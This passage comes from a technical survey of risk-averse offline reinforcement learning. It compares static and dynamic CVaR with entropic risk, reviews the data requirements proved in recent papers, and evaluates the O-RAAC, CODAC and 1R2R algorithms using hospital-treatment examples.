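The error comes from the order of the choices. The true problem fixes a policy and then finds the worst reweighting for it, whereas the recursive method fixes a reweighting and then finds the best policy for it. Let w be the reweighted probability of state 1. At w = 1, the safe action is worth 0, but the risk level in state 1 is also 1, so the method chooses the risky action, whose mean is 40. The method's value is lowest at w = 0.6, where both actions appear to be worth 4. The method can therefore choose the risky action, even though its true CVaR is −14.

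The recursion still correctly evaluates a policy chosen in advance, which Hau and colleagues suggest is why the mistake went unnoticed. Adding the budget to the state also remains valid. Hau and colleagues also prove that a similar recursion finds the best policy for value at risk, because the calculation takes a maximum over levels instead of a minimum and the order of the two maximisations does not matter.

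Godbout and Durand found that the problem is not limited to one algorithm. They constructed a decision process in which no single policy that acts on the state and the running risk level is optimal for every starting risk level. They recommend training a separate policy for each risk level that matters.

### What dynamic risk gains and loses

Dynamic risk avoids these difficulties by definition. It replaces the average in the Bellman equation with the risk measure:

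V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ × ρ(V(s′)) }

For entropic risk, Bahrami and colleagues explain that a single policy that depends only on the current state is optimal from every state. The agent has no budget to track, and an optimal plan stays optimal as time passes.

Dynamic CVaR is harder to interpret than static CVaR. Gagne and Dayan illustrate why in a second paper from 2021, *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice*, with a series of stages that each pay +1 with probability 90% and −1 with probability 10%. Over ten stages, the mean total is 8 and static CVaR at α = 0.1 is 4.3. Dynamic CVaR at the same level is −10, because it adds up the worst tenth of every stage, which is −1 each time. The probability of a total of −10 is one in ten billion. Adding another favourable stage would lower dynamic CVaR to −11.

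This compounding can lead to strange choices. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan) extends its example with a loss of 5 that occurs only after four unlucky transitions in a row, each with probability 10%. Dynamic CVaR at 0.1 propagates the −5 back to the start, so the policy accepts a certain loss of 4 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 5. Under static CVaR, a plan that takes the safe option after the first setback is worth −0.005.

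Dynamic CVaR is not always more cautious than static CVaR. The 2002 paper by Artzner and colleagues has a two-step example at level 0.01 where the CVaR after the first step is 1 whichever way that step turns out, so the dynamic value is 1. The static value is lower, at 0.625, because the worst 1% of all outcomes, measured from the start, leaves out some good outcomes that raised the tail average in one branch. A level of 0.1 therefore means different things in the two versions, and a hospital cannot carry it over from one to the other.

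Dynamic risk has a clear meaning as protection against a changed environment. Rigter and colleagues describe it as the expected return when an adversary alters the transition probabilities at every step, within limits set by the risk measure. For CVaR at 0.1, the adversary can make any transition up to ten times as likely at each step. This suits a hospital worried that its daily transition probabilities are wrong, but it is of little use for predicting how the worst-off tenth of patients will fare.

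Some algorithms follow a third rule, choosing in each state the action whose remaining return has the highest CVaR at a fixed level. Luo and colleagues cite counterexamples by Lim and Malik from 2022 in which this rule does not produce the best policy for either static or dynamic CVaR.

Gagne and Dayan compare all three on a small grid. The reward is 3 for leaving on the right, −2 for leaving on the left, and −15 for falling off the bottom. Every move risks a slip downwards, and moves to the right are twice as likely to slip. At α = 0.18, the static policy heads right from every square, even on the bottom row. The dynamic policy heads left from the start. The policy with the fixed level starts right but turns back if it slips, even though it would head right again from the starting square.

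## Guarantees for risk-averse policies learned from a fixed dataset

The risk measures described so far are calculated from known outcome probabilities. A hospital has only estimates, so a risk-averse learner also needs a penalty for scarce data. The penalty is easy to add, but its guarantees are harder to prove because the proof for average returns relies on a property of averages that risk measures lack. Three recent papers address this problem in different ways, and their guarantees require very different amounts of data.

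### A penalty inside a risk-averse Bellman equation

For dynamic risk, pessimistic value iteration uses the risk measure ρ in place of the average:

Q̂(s, a) = r̂(s, a) + ρ̂(V̂(s′)) − b(s, a)

Here ρ̂ is the risk measure computed from the recorded frequencies of the next states. The penalty b(s, a) must be at least as large as the error in ρ̂, which can be much larger than the error in an average. Suppose the records of the bold policy show 5% of patients getting no healthy years and 80% getting ten, but the true figures are 6% and 79%. The true mean is then 0.10 years below the recorded one, while the entropic risk at β = 0.5 is 0.25 years below and CVaR at α = 0.1 is 0.40 years below.

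The other difficulty is how errors carry over from one day to the next. In the proof for average returns, the gap between the best policy's true value V* and the estimate V̂ is the day's own error plus the expected gap on the following day. That works because E[V*] − E[V̂] = E[V* − V̂]. For CVaR, entropic risk and the other concave measures, there is only an inequality:

ρ(V*) − ρ(V̂) ≤ E_w[V* − V̂]

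where E_w is the average under the reweighting of probabilities that is worst for V̂. Under dynamic CVaR, the factors of up to 1/α multiply from day to day, so at α = 0.1 an error in a state reached on the fourth day can count 1,000 times as much as the state's real frequency would suggest. Even the best policy may seldom visit such a state, so the records can be thin there although C* is small.

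The reweighting does no harm on the learned policy's own path, because pessimism ensures that all the errors there have the harmless sign, and reweighting does not change their signs.

### Entropic risk in linear problems

Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Pessimism Meets Risk*, avoid the reweighting by working with exponentials. They apply entropic risk to the total reward over H steps, with each reward between 0 and 1, and assume that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in d known features. In the sign convention used here, the Bellman equation can be written as

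exp(−βQ(s, a)) = exp(−βr(s, a)) × E[exp(−βV(s′))]

The right side contains an ordinary average, so errors in the exponentials add up along the best policy's path under its real probabilities. A single logarithm at the end converts them to errors in value. No exponential is smaller than e^(−βH), so this conversion multiplies the error by at most e^(βH)/β. The more obvious approach is to measure the error in value at every step, but Zhang and colleagues note that earlier analyses that did this had an extra factor of e^(βH²). With β = 0.5 and H = 10, e^(βH) is 148 and e^(βH²) is about 5 × 10²¹.

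The algorithm works backwards from the last step. At each step it fits a linear prediction of e^(βH) × (1 − exp(−βV̂(s′))), a rescaled exponential that always lies between 0 and e^(βH) − 1. It then undoes the rescaling, adds a penalty and takes the logarithm. The penalty is added here because a larger exp(−βQ) means a lower Q. Its size is a multiple of √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), the same measure of thin data as in the linear theory for average returns. Up to constants and logarithms,

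loss ≤ d × (e^(βH) − 1)/β × Σ E_π*[√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ)]

The theorem holds without assumptions about coverage, but the bound is small only if the dataset covers the directions the best policy uses. As β tends to 0, the middle factor tends to H and the bound reduces to the known one for average returns.

If the dataset is large enough and covers every feature direction to some degree, Zhang and colleagues can replace d with √d in their bound. Under the same coverage condition, a second algorithm gives less weight to records whose next-state values vary more. Its bound is never worse than the first algorithm's but may require a larger dataset to apply.

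The sum in the bound shrinks as one over the square root of the number of recorded courses, so the data needed grow with the square of (e^(βH) − 1)/β. Over ten steps, β = 0.1 requires about three times as much data as optimizing the average return, and β = 0.5 requires about 870 times as much. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that some exponential factor is unavoidable, as it is in online learning, but they do not prove a lower bound for fixed data.

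### Tail averages and other certainty equivalents

Wang and colleagues cover every optimized certainty equivalent, including CVaR, in problems with finitely many states, H steps and rewards between 0 and 1. Their algorithm for static risk tracks the remaining budget, which turns the objective into an ordinary expectation of a utility u, so the proof for average returns carries over almost unchanged. The algorithm runs pessimistic value iteration over the states and a grid of budgets, with a penalty of

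2HL√(2 log(SAHK/δ)/n(s, a))

where K is the number of recorded courses of treatment and L is the steepest slope of u. It then chooses the starting budget b with the highest b + V̂(s₁, b).

Tracking the budget requires no extra records. The budget changes by a known rule, so each patient's move from one state to the next improves the estimates for every budget. The penalty therefore depends only on the count for the state and action.

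With C* as the coverage coefficient, the loss is at most of order

H²L × √(C*S/K) + (1 + L)ς

where ς is the spacing of the budget grid and the first term omits constants and logarithms. The proof counts one action per state, but a policy that follows a budget may use several. To be safe, S should be read as the number of state-action pairs that the best policy uses, which is at most S × A.

Risk aversion enters the formula through the slope L, which is 1 for the mean, 1 + 2λH for the truncated mean-variance measure and 1/α for CVaR. The number of courses sufficient for a given loss grows as L². Over ten steps, a variance penalty of λ = 0.1 therefore multiplies that number by 9, and CVaR at α = 0.1 multiplies it by 100. With 1,000 states, C* = 4 and a target loss of 1 out of a possible 10, the formula gives 40 million courses for the mean and 4 billion for CVaR, ignoring constants and logarithms.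 The grid has a much smaller effect, adding at most 0.11 to the CVaR loss at a spacing of 0.01.

Wang and colleagues state a similar theorem for dynamic risk, but its proof fails for CVaR. One step uses the inequality

ρ(V*) − ρ(V̂) ≤ E[V* − V̂]

with the real probabilities where the reweighted ones belong. Suppose V* is always 1, while V̂ is 0 with probability α and 1 otherwise. Then the left side is 1 and the right side is only α.

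The bound itself, not just its proof, fails for dynamic CVaR in general. Suppose a patient relapses each day with probability α and otherwise recovers for good. After m relapses in a row, doctors choose between a drug that always works and one that never does. Dynamic CVaR gives this choice full weight, so the policy's value is 1 with the right drug and 0 with the wrong one. But it takes about 1/α^m patients to produce one record of the choice, which is 100,000 patients when α = 0.1 and m = 5. If doctors pick each drug half the time, C* is 2 however large m is. As α shrinks, the data needed grow faster than the theorem's 1/α² once m reaches 3.

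The theorem for static risk does not use the faulty step, so its dependence on 1/α² applies to the average outcome of the worst-off patients over the whole course, not to CVaR reapplied each day.

### Recursive entropic risk

Bahrami and colleagues study treatment with no fixed end, a discount factor γ and finitely many states. They apply entropic risk at every step with the same β. The effective horizon is h = 1/(1 − γ), which is also the highest possible return when rewards are at most 1, and it equals 10 when γ = 0.9. Their algorithm repeats the update

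V̂(s) = max{0, max over a of [r(s, a) − (γ/β) log Σ P̂(s′|s, a) exp(−βV̂(s′)) − b(s, a)]}

until the values settle. P̂ holds the recorded transition frequencies and the rewards are known. For an action with no records, the penalty is h. For one with n records out of N in total, it is the smaller of h and

(4√2/β) × [√((e^(βh) + e^(−βh) − 2)ℓ/n) + (e^(βh) − 1)ℓ/n] + 4/N

where ℓ is a logarithm of the size of the problem. With 1,000 states, ten actions, 10 million records, h = 10 and a 5% risk of error, ℓ is about 32. An action then needs about 1,700 records in a given state before its penalty drops below the highest possible return at β = 0.1. At β = 1 it needs about 830,000.

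For a small target loss ε, the number of records that is enough has the order

S·C* / (d*_min (1 − γ)²ε²) × (e^(βh) + e^(−βh) − 2)/β²

where C* is the clipped version of the coefficient and d*_min is the smallest share of its time that the best policy spends in any state. The last factor measures the cost of risk aversion. At h = 10 it is 100 as β tends to 0, about 109 at β = 0.1, 586 at β = 0.5 and 22,000 at β = 1.

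This requirement grows much more slowly than the one in the linear theory. For a horizon of 10, the table shows how many times more data each bound requires than it does for the average return.

| β | Zhang and colleagues | Bahrami and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| 0.5 | 870 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 4.9 million | 220 |

The settings differ, so only the growth is comparable. The growth differs because the two analyses treat the final logarithm differently. A given error in the average exponential causes a larger error in its logarithm when the average is small. Zhang and colleagues allow for the smallest possible average. But the average is that small only when nearly every patient does well, in which case the outcomes vary little and the estimate is accurate. Bahrami and colleagues use Bernstein's inequality to account for both effects.

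In the worst case, a patient gets the lowest return with probability 1/(1 + e^(βh)) and the highest otherwise. At β = 1 and h = 10, one patient in 22,000 gets no healthy years and everyone else gets ten. The rare bad outcome lowers the mean by less than 0.0005 years but lowers the entropic risk from 10 to 9.31, so a hospital with this objective would give up more than half a year for every patient to avoid it. If a drug has 1,000 records, there is about a 96% chance that none of them shows this outcome, and no algorithm could then distinguish the drug from a safe one with the same records.

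Bahrami and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any algorithm, there is a problem on which it misses the target loss with probability at least 1/8 unless the dataset has on the order of

S·C* / ((1 − γ)ε²) × (e^(βh) + e^(−βh) − 2)/β²

records. The exponential growth is therefore unavoidable in the worst case. In their hard problems, each decision leads to either the highest reward or none, and the actions differ slightly in the chances. The theorem applies only to very small target losses, below about 0.0035 at β = 1 and γ = 0.9, although the example of the rare disaster shows that a coarse target can also require tens of thousands of records.

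### The price of the worst state

The two bounds of Bahrami and colleagues differ by a factor of 1/((1 − γ)d*_min). With 1,000 states, d*_min cannot exceed 1/1,000, so at γ = 0.9 the factor is at least 10,000.

The factor 1/d*_min comes from how the proof handles the nonlinear objective. The proof bounds the gap everywhere by the largest penalty on the best policy's action in any state, rather than following errors along that policy's path, where they would need reweighting. It then uses d*_min to limit how few records the state with the largest penalty can have. If the best policy never visits some state, d*_min is 0 and the guarantee is empty. This removes part of the appeal of C*, which was meant to make such states irrelevant. For example, if organ failure is a state in a hospital's model and the best treatment policy always prevents it, the theorem gives no guarantee. Bahrami and colleagues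 leave it to future work to remove this factor.

An earlier route had a stronger coverage condition still. Bahrami and colleagues describe a 2024 paper by Runyu Zhang, Hu and Li, who showed that recursive entropic risk is equivalent to a form of robust optimisation. In that form, an adversary changes the transition probabilities and pays a price for doing so. Their algorithm works with general function classes, but the data must cover whatever any policy might do under a whole range of altered probabilities. Translated to a finite number of states, their bound has the order

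S·C²·e^(2βh) / ((1 − γ)⁴β²ε²)

where C is related to coverage of all policies and can be far larger than C*, as in the infected-patient example. The bound does not contain d*_min, however, so neither result is better in every respect.

### Whether CVaR must cost so much

The upper and lower bounds on the amount of data needed both grow exponentially for entropic risk, but the 1/α² factor for CVaR comes only from an upper bound. A better algorithm might therefore need less data, or a better proof might show that the existing algorithm already does.

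Wang and colleagues do give a lower bound for every utility u. For any algorithm, there is a problem on which the loss is at least of order

[u(ρH − b*) − u(−b*)] × √(C*SH/K)

In this formula ρ is a fraction between 0 and 1, not a risk measure, and b* is the budget between 0 and ρH that maximises

b + u(ρH − b)/(2H) + (1 − 1/(2H)) × u(−b)

For CVaR, u is 0 for positive arguments and u(−b) = −b/α. The expression to maximise is b × (1 − (1 − 1/(2H))/α). If α is below 1 − 1/(2H), this is negative for every positive b, so b* is 0. The first factor of the lower bound becomes u(ρH) − u(0), which is also 0. With ten steps, the bound is 0 for every α below 0.95, which includes the levels people would use to guard against disasters.

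The reason is that the bound comes from a hard problem in which the good outcome has a probability of only 1/(2H), or 5% with ten steps, and all other patients get a return of 0. The worst tenth of patients then get 0 whichever drug the policy chooses, so a bad choice doesn't lower their average return, which is the CVaR. A useful lower bound for CVaR would need a problem in which disasters are rare and good outcomes are common.

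The comparison with entropic risk has a different fault, which is that it uses a convex utility. To show that the bound grows exponentially, Wang and colleagues insert u(t) = (e^(ct) − 1)/c with a positive c. This function describes a risk-seeking hospital and violates their own requirement that u be concave. The risk-averse utility is (1 − e^(−βt))/β. With H = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the first factor approaches 5 as β tends to 0 and is 1.05 at β = 1, compared with 147 for the convex function at c = 1. For risk-averse learners, the evidence that exponential growth is necessary comes from Bahrami and colleagues.

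Research on online learning suggests that CVaR could require less data. In *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023) studied a learner that gathers its own data and measured its regret, the total shortfall from the best achievable CVaR over K courses. For returns scaled to between 0 and 1, they proved that no algorithm can guarantee a regret of smaller order than √(SAK/α). Dividing by K gives an average loss of √(SA/(αK)), so the number of courses needed to reach a given average loss grows as 1/α.

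Their argument starts from two drugs that either work or fail. One fails in a share α of patients and the other in a share α − ε. The first drug fails for everyone in the worst-off share α, so its CVaR is 0, while the second drug's CVaR is ε/α. Telling the drugs apart takes about α/ε² records, or 1/(αg²), where g = ε/α is the difference in CVaR. This holds however the records were collected, so the factor of 1/α is also unavoidable with fixed datasets.

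In this example, the data needed grows more slowly than 1/α² as α shrinks, because rarer failures also produce less noise. Dividing an error by α would multiply the data needed by 1/α² if the noise stayed the same. But an outcome that occurs in a share α of patients has a variance of α(1 − α), which is 0.09 at α = 0.1, compared with 0.25 for a drug that works half the time. Estimating the tail average as precisely as the mean therefore takes 100 × 0.09/0.25 = 36 times as many records. At α = 0.01 it takes 396 times as many, compared with 10,000 under 1/α². The penalty in the 2026 algorithm for fixed data uses only the range of the utility, so the lower variance does not reduce it.

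Wang, Kallus and Sun's regret bound matches their lower bound, up to logarithmic factors, only when returns have a continuous distribution whose density never gets too low. Otherwise their bound is √(SAK)/α, which again implies that the number of courses needed grows as 1/α². Many medical outcomes, such as recovery or death, are not continuous. Chen (2026), in *Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI*, removed the condition on the return distribution without changing the algorithm.

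The proof uses the starting budget b that the algorithm selects. The estimated CVaR for b is b minus 1/α times the estimated average shortfall below b. A budget of 0 has no shortfall, so its estimated CVaR is 0, and the estimate for the selected budget must be at least 0. The estimated average shortfall is therefore at most αb, which is at most α. Because the shortfall lies between 0 and 1, its variance is no greater than its mean, so the variance is also at most α, apart from estimation error.

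The improvement applies to the main term of the bound. The remaining terms still contain 1/α, and Chen calculates that the main term dominates only when K is at least of order S²A²H⁴/α² and S³AH²/α. With 1,000 states, ten actions, ten steps and α = 0.1, the first threshold is 10¹⁴ courses, again ignoring constants.

The step from the selected budget to a small variance does not itself require exploration, so a similar argument might work for a fixed dataset with a variance-based penalty. None of these papers proves such a bound. For static CVaR learned from a fixed dataset, the amount of data needed is known to be at least of order 1/α, and order 1/α² is enough.

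## Algorithms that avoid both thin data and bad outcomes

The guarantees for risk-averse policies cover problems with finitely many states or known linear features. For continuous measurements, researchers instead use neural networks, combining a remedy for thin data, such as imitation or a penalty on unrecorded actions, with a critic that predicts the whole distribution of returns rather than its average.

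### Reading CVaR off a distributional critic

An ordinary critic assigns the bold policy a value of 8.6 healthy years, the same value it would assign to a policy that gave every patient exactly 8.6. A distributional critic outputs quantiles of the return instead. The quantile at level τ, written Z(s, a; τ), is the return that a fraction τ of runs fall at or below. With twenty quantiles, each representing 5% of patients, the bold policy has one quantile at 0, three at 4 and sixteen at 10.

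CVaR at level α is the average of the quantiles below α. At α = 0.1 these are the lowest two of the twenty, 0 and 4, and their average is 2, the correct value. Other spectral risk measures weight the same quantiles differently, so one critic can be used with several risk measures.

Records contain single outcomes, not quantiles, so the critic learns by quantile regression. If the current estimate is q and the outcome is z, the loss is

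- τ × (z − q) if the outcome is above the estimate
- (1 − τ) × (q − z) if it is below.

Raising q slightly reduces the loss by τ per unit for each outcome above q and increases it by 1 − τ per unit for each outcome below q. These changes cancel when a fraction τ of the outcomes lies below q, so q is the τ-quantile. Implicit Q-learning applies the same weights to squared errors.

The outcomes themselves come from a distributional form of the Bellman equation:

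Z(s, a) = r + γZ(s′, a′)

Here the equals sign means that both sides have the same distribution. For each record, the algorithm chooses a′ from the current policy, draws a random quantile level τ′ for the next state, and treats r + γZ(s′, a′; τ′) as one outcome.

The spread of these quantiles measures how much patients' results vary, not how many patients there were. Every quantile for the rescue drug is 1 because its only two recorded results were lucky cures. A distributional critic therefore needs a separate safeguard against thin data.

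Most of these algorithms also apply CVaR again in each state at a fixed level. Moghimi and Ku call this iterative risk, and in general it optimises neither static nor dynamic CVaR. In the relapse example, this leads to choosing the safe drug, which gives a static CVaR of 0 instead of 0.7.

### O-RAAC: imitation with a cautious correction

Armengol Urpí, Curi and Krause (2021), in *Risk-Averse Offline Reinforcement Learning*, presented the first algorithm designed to learn a risk-averse policy entirely offline. Like batch-constrained Q-learning, O-RAAC imitates the recorded actions and adjusts them slightly:

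action = b + κ × ξ(s, b)

Here b is an imitated action, ξ is a correction between −1 and 1, and κ limits its size. Training chooses ξ to maximise the critic's CVaR. The policy copies the recorded actions when κ is near 0, but can choose actions on which the critic has no training data when κ is near 1. The best values were between 0.05 and 0.5, depending on the robot.

Because the correction shifts an action by at most κ, it cannot easily choose between different behaviors in the dataset. Suppose half the doctors gave a dose of 1 and the other half gave a dose of 3. With κ = 0.25, half the patients would still get a dose between 2.75 and 3.25, even if the critic had learned that high doses are dangerous.

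To test the risk-averse part alone, Armengol Urpí and colleagues removed the imitation network and let the agent collect its own data. The task was to drive a simulated car to a goal. The agent lost 10 points at each step and gained 370 for reaching the goal. Every step above a speed limit carried a 20% chance of a 25-point penalty.

| Agent | Mean | CVaR at 0.1 | Steps above the limit | Total steps |
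|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse | 48.0 | 48.0 | 0 | 33 |
| Risk-neutral | 79.8 | 15.6 | 13 | 24 |

The risk-averse agent stayed below the limit, so it never risked a fine and its mean and CVaR are equal. The other agent exceeded the limit on thirteen steps and received 2.6 fines on average, but about 5.4 in the worst tenth of runs. The extra 2.8 fines lowered its score by 70 points, which is roughly the gap between its mean and its CVaR.

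A third agent maximised CVaR assuming normally distributed returns. It drove as fast as the risk-neutral one, which Armengol Urpí and colleagues attribute to that assumption. But a normal distribution with the right mean and variance would give the fast policy a CVaR of about 16.5, close to the true value and far below 48. The agent must have misjudged the variance, so the result is weak evidence on whether a critic needs the full shape of the distribution.

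The offline tests used D4RL recordings of three simulated robots. These robots move deterministically, so Armengol Urpí and colleagues added random penalties. HalfCheetah, for example, had a 10% chance of losing 70 points at each step above a speed limit. The table shows CVaR at 0.1 for O-RAAC trained at two risk levels, and for the better of two risk-neutral offline methods.

| Dataset | O-RAAC trained at 0.1 | O-RAAC trained at 0.25 | Risk-neutral |
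|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 214 | **252** | 66 |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 595 | **695** | 556 |
| Walker2d, medium | **751** | 497 | 517 |
| Walker2d, expert | **1,172** | 670 | 1,017 |
| Hopper, medium | **1,416** | 1,108 | 1,252 |
| Hopper, expert | **980** | 730 | 852 |

Training at 0.1 beat the risk-neutral methods on every dataset. It also gave a better CVaR at 0.1 than training at 0.25 on four datasets, by 28% to 75%, but a worse one on both HalfCheetah datasets. The difference on the expert dataset could easily be noise, since the scores from training at 0.1 had a standard deviation of 191 over five training runs. The difference on the medium dataset is harder to dismiss, because the standard deviations were only 36 and 14. Noisy tail estimates are a likely reason. The algorithm estimated CVaR at 0.1 from eight sampled quantiles, all in the part of the distribution where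 the critic has the fewest outcomes to learn from.

The HalfCheetah penalty is too frequent to be much like a rare disaster, since a robot that ran above the limit for all 200 steps would receive about twenty penalties per run. The penalty averages 7 points per fast step, so a risk-neutral learner has a good reason to slow down too. This helps explain why O-RAAC also had a higher mean return than the risk-neutral methods on all three expert datasets, although it was slightly behind on the medium ones.

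Armengol Urpí and colleagues also argue that maximising CVaR amounts to maximising a pessimistic estimate of the mean, because CVaR is the mean under the worst permitted reweighting. Their own results show that this kind of pessimism does little to correct for thin data. Without the imitation network, CVaR fell from 1,416 to 71 on medium Hopper data and from 751 to 55 on medium Walker2d data. A critic that overestimates the return of an unfamiliar action can also overestimate the worst tenth of its returns.

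### CODAC: lowering every quantile

Ma, Jayaraman and Bastani (2021), in *Conservative Offline Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, carried the penalty of conservative Q-learning (CQL) over to quantiles. Their algorithm, CODAC, adds to the critic's loss a term

λ × E[c₀(s, a) × Z(s, a; τ)]

averaged over the records and over all levels τ. Setting the derivative to zero gives the update. When the rest of the loss is the squared distance between the learned quantiles and their targets, it is

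Z(s, a; τ) = target quantile − λc₀(s, a)/2

In practice, c₀ is set as in CQL, to ν(a|s)/π_b(a|s) − 1, so the quantiles drop most for actions to which the learner gives a much higher probability than their share of the dataset.

Suppose doctors gave the bold treatment to 10% of patients and the steady one to 90%, while ν gives each half the weight. Then c₀ is 4 for the bold treatment and −0.44 for the steady one. With λ = 1, the bold treatment's quantiles all fall by 2 years, from 0, 4 and 10 to −2, 2 and 8. Its mean drops from 8.6 to 6.6 and its CVaR from 2 to 0. The steady treatment's mean rises from 7 to 7.22, so even a learner that maximizes only the mean would now choose it. The penalty leads to the risk-averse choice even though it depends only on how common each treatment is.

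The shift is also the same at every quantile level, even though the same records determine the lower tail much less precisely than the mean. A λ large enough to protect the least certain quantile therefore makes the estimate of the mean lower than it needs to be.

Ma and colleagues proved that a large enough λ makes every quantile a lower bound. For a policy π and an accepted risk of error δ, let

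Δ(s, a) = (1/ζ) × √(5S log(4SA/δ)/n(s, a))

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions and n(s, a) is the number of records. If λ is at least 2Δ(s, a)/c₀(s, a) for every state and action, then with probability at least 1 − δ each learned quantile is at or below the true quantile of π's return, at all levels simultaneously. The mean, CVaR and every other weighted average of the quantiles are then lower bounds too.

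The proof first bounds the error of one update, using the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality and a similar bound for transition frequencies to limit how wrong the estimated share of patients below any given return can be. Dividing this error by ζ, the lowest permitted density of returns, converts it into an error in the quantile. If the penalty exceeds the quantile error everywhere, an update that starts from the true quantiles lowers them all. Further updates can only lower them more, and discounting keeps the total drop finite.

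The theorem assumes that

- the problem has finitely many states and actions
- every action appears in the records for every recorded state
- the critic can represent any smooth distribution, which rules out the approximations of a neural network
- returns have a smooth distribution whose density is at least ζ everywhere between the lowest and highest possible returns
- c₀ is positive for every state and action.

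The density condition excludes outcomes such as recovery or death. It also means the bound requires a lot of data, because a density can exceed ζ everywhere only if ζ is at most one divided by the range of returns. With 1,000 states, ten actions and δ = 0.05, Δ is therefore larger than the whole range until a state-action pair has about 68,000 records. All 10,000 pairs would need that many, because the condition on λ covers them all.

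The last condition conflicts with the practical penalty, whose c₀ is negative for well-recorded actions, including the steady treatment in the example. Ma and colleagues point out that adding a constant to c₀ fixes this, but the algorithm they trained does not add it. They prove a weaker property for the practical c₀, that the penalty widens the gap between recorded actions and those favoured by ν. CQL has the same trade-off between its two losses.

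In their experiments, removing the penalty lowered the normalised score from 111.9 to 25.8 on medium-expert Hopper data and from 111.3 to 5.9 on the Walker2d equivalent. The estimates were mostly cautious. On Walker2d with random penalties, the predicted CVaR for mixed data was 60 and the actual CVaR was 86, while for medium-expert data the predicted value was −128 and the actual value was 265. O-RAAC's critic, on mixed data without the random penalties, predicted a mean return of 770,000 when the actual figure was 118.

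The clearest test of risk aversion was a navigation task in which a robot had to reach a target quickly, but a region on the way carried a small chance of a large penalty. The data came from training a risk-neutral agent, so many recorded runs crossed the region. One version of the task used a simple moving point as the robot, and the other used Ant, a simulated four-legged robot.

| Method | Point, mean | Point, CVaR at 0.1 | Ant, mean | Ant, CVaR at 0.1 |
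|---|---|---|---|---|
| CODAC trained for CVaR | **−6.1** | **−14.7** | −456 | **−687** |
| CODAC trained for the mean | −8.6 | −52.0 | **−433** | −847 |
| CQL | −7.5 | −43.4 | −968 | −1,887 |
| O-RAAC | −10.7 | −64.1 | −788 | −1,247 |

In the point version, CODAC trained for CVaR never entered the risky region. O-RAAC was also meant to avoid it, but spent more time there than any other offline method because it stayed close to a risk-neutral agent's actions. The safe route in this version also had the best mean return, so the methods that aimed for the mean failed at their own objective. Part of CODAC's advantage here therefore comes from better learning rather than from a preference for avoiding risk. In the Ant version, a better tail did come with a slightly lower mean.

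Training for CVaR helped less consistently on robots with random penalties. On four of six medium and mixed datasets, CODAC achieved a better CVaR when trained for CVaR than when trained for the mean. On the medium Walker2d dataset, training for CVaR gave a much worse CVaR than training for the mean (902 against 1,159), and plain CQL beat both with 1,344. Ma and colleagues suggest that means and tails are closely correlated in these datasets and that noisy CVaR estimates make training unstable.

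Learning quantiles of the return seems to help even when risk is irrelevant. On the twelve standard D4RL datasets, CODAC trained to maximize mean return scores 60.8 on average, compared with 52.4 for CQL and 20.1 for O-RAAC. About half of CODAC's lead over CQL comes from the mixed Hopper dataset, where CODAC scores 100.2 and CQL scores 48.6.

### 1R2R: one mechanism for both kinds of uncertainty

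O-RAAC and CODAC each add risk aversion to a separate remedy for thin data. Rigter and colleagues use risk aversion for both. Their algorithm, 1R2R, trains an ensemble of models to predict the next state and reward, then generates simulated experience that is deliberately unlucky:

1. Start from a recorded state and choose an action with the current policy.
2. Draw several possible next states, each from a randomly chosen model in the ensemble.
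3. Rank them by the critic's estimate of their value, and continue from one picked at random among the worst fraction α.
4. Repeat for a few steps, then train the policy with a standard algorithm on a mixture of simulated and recorded experience.

As in the one-step example, randomness in the environment and disagreement between the models both widen the spread of next states, so the policy learns to avoid both. The procedure only approximates dynamic CVaR because the recorded experience in the mixture is not reweighted.

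Rigter and colleagues derive a formula for a simple case, in which value changes linearly with the next state and both uncertainties are normal. At α = 0.1 it becomes

CVaR = mean value − 1.755 × |K| × √(σ_E² + σ_A²)

where K is the slope, σ_E is the standard deviation due to thin data and σ_A the one due to chance. Because the two are combined under a square root, each weakens the effect of the other. With K = 1 and no chance variation, raising σ_E from 0 to 0.5 lowers the score by 0.88. If σ_A is 1, the same increase lowers it by only 0.21. The algorithm is thus least wary of unfamiliar treatments where patients' responses vary most. Rigter and colleagues leave separate control of the two uncertainties to future work.

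They first checked that the mechanism handles thin data, using the standard deterministic robots. On random data for Hopper and Walker2d, training diverged in at least one run both when they removed the reweighting and when they kept it but used a single model. O-RAAC similarly failed without imitation. Aversion to a spread of outcomes protects against thin data only if thin data widen the spread, and the ensemble makes that happen.

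The remaining tests scored each method by its static CVaR at 0.1, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance.

In the currency task, an agent must exchange 100 units of one currency for another before a deadline while the rate moves at random. This randomness is part of the task, not an added penalty. CODAC scored 67.6 and 1R2R scored 64.0. Two risk-neutral methods, RAMBO and TD3+BC, scored 28.7 and 27.0, although their average results were close to 100. Of all the methods tested, only CODAC and 1R2R behaved cautiously. O-RAAC did not, although it was also trained for a risk-averse objective.

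The HIV task simulates a patient described by six concentrations of cells and viruses. The policy sets the doses of two drugs whose effectiveness varies at random, and the reward falls as doses rise, to represent side effects. 1R2R scored 53.9 and RAMBO scored 52.5. RAMBO also uses learned models with pessimistic transitions but has no aversion to randomness in outcomes, so the similar scores suggest that most of the benefit on this task came from handling thin data well.

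For the last test, Rigter and colleagues pushed the Hopper and Walker2d robots with random forces, which can make them fall. 1R2R did considerably better overall than O-RAAC and CODAC. But TD3+BC and CQL, which ignore risk, had the best CVaR on several datasets, and 1R2R was weakest on the medium-expert datasets, which mix two styles of behaviour. Implicit Q-learning did well on the deterministic robot tasks but very poorly on all the stochastic ones, so rankings from the usual benchmarks may not carry over to stochastic problems.

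Many of the differences are also uncertain. On one Hopper dataset with moderate forces, four of the scores lie between 33 and 75, with standard deviations of 26 to 36 over five training runs.

1R2R optimises dynamic risk, but Rigter and colleagues evaluated it on static CVaR. They chose the training risk level, α, and the length of simulated runs by testing which settings gave the best static CVaR in the real environment, so α was in effect a tuned hyperparameter. The results show that training on unlucky simulations can produce cautious policies, but they do not show how to choose α when such tests are impossible.

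### Optimising the tail of the whole course

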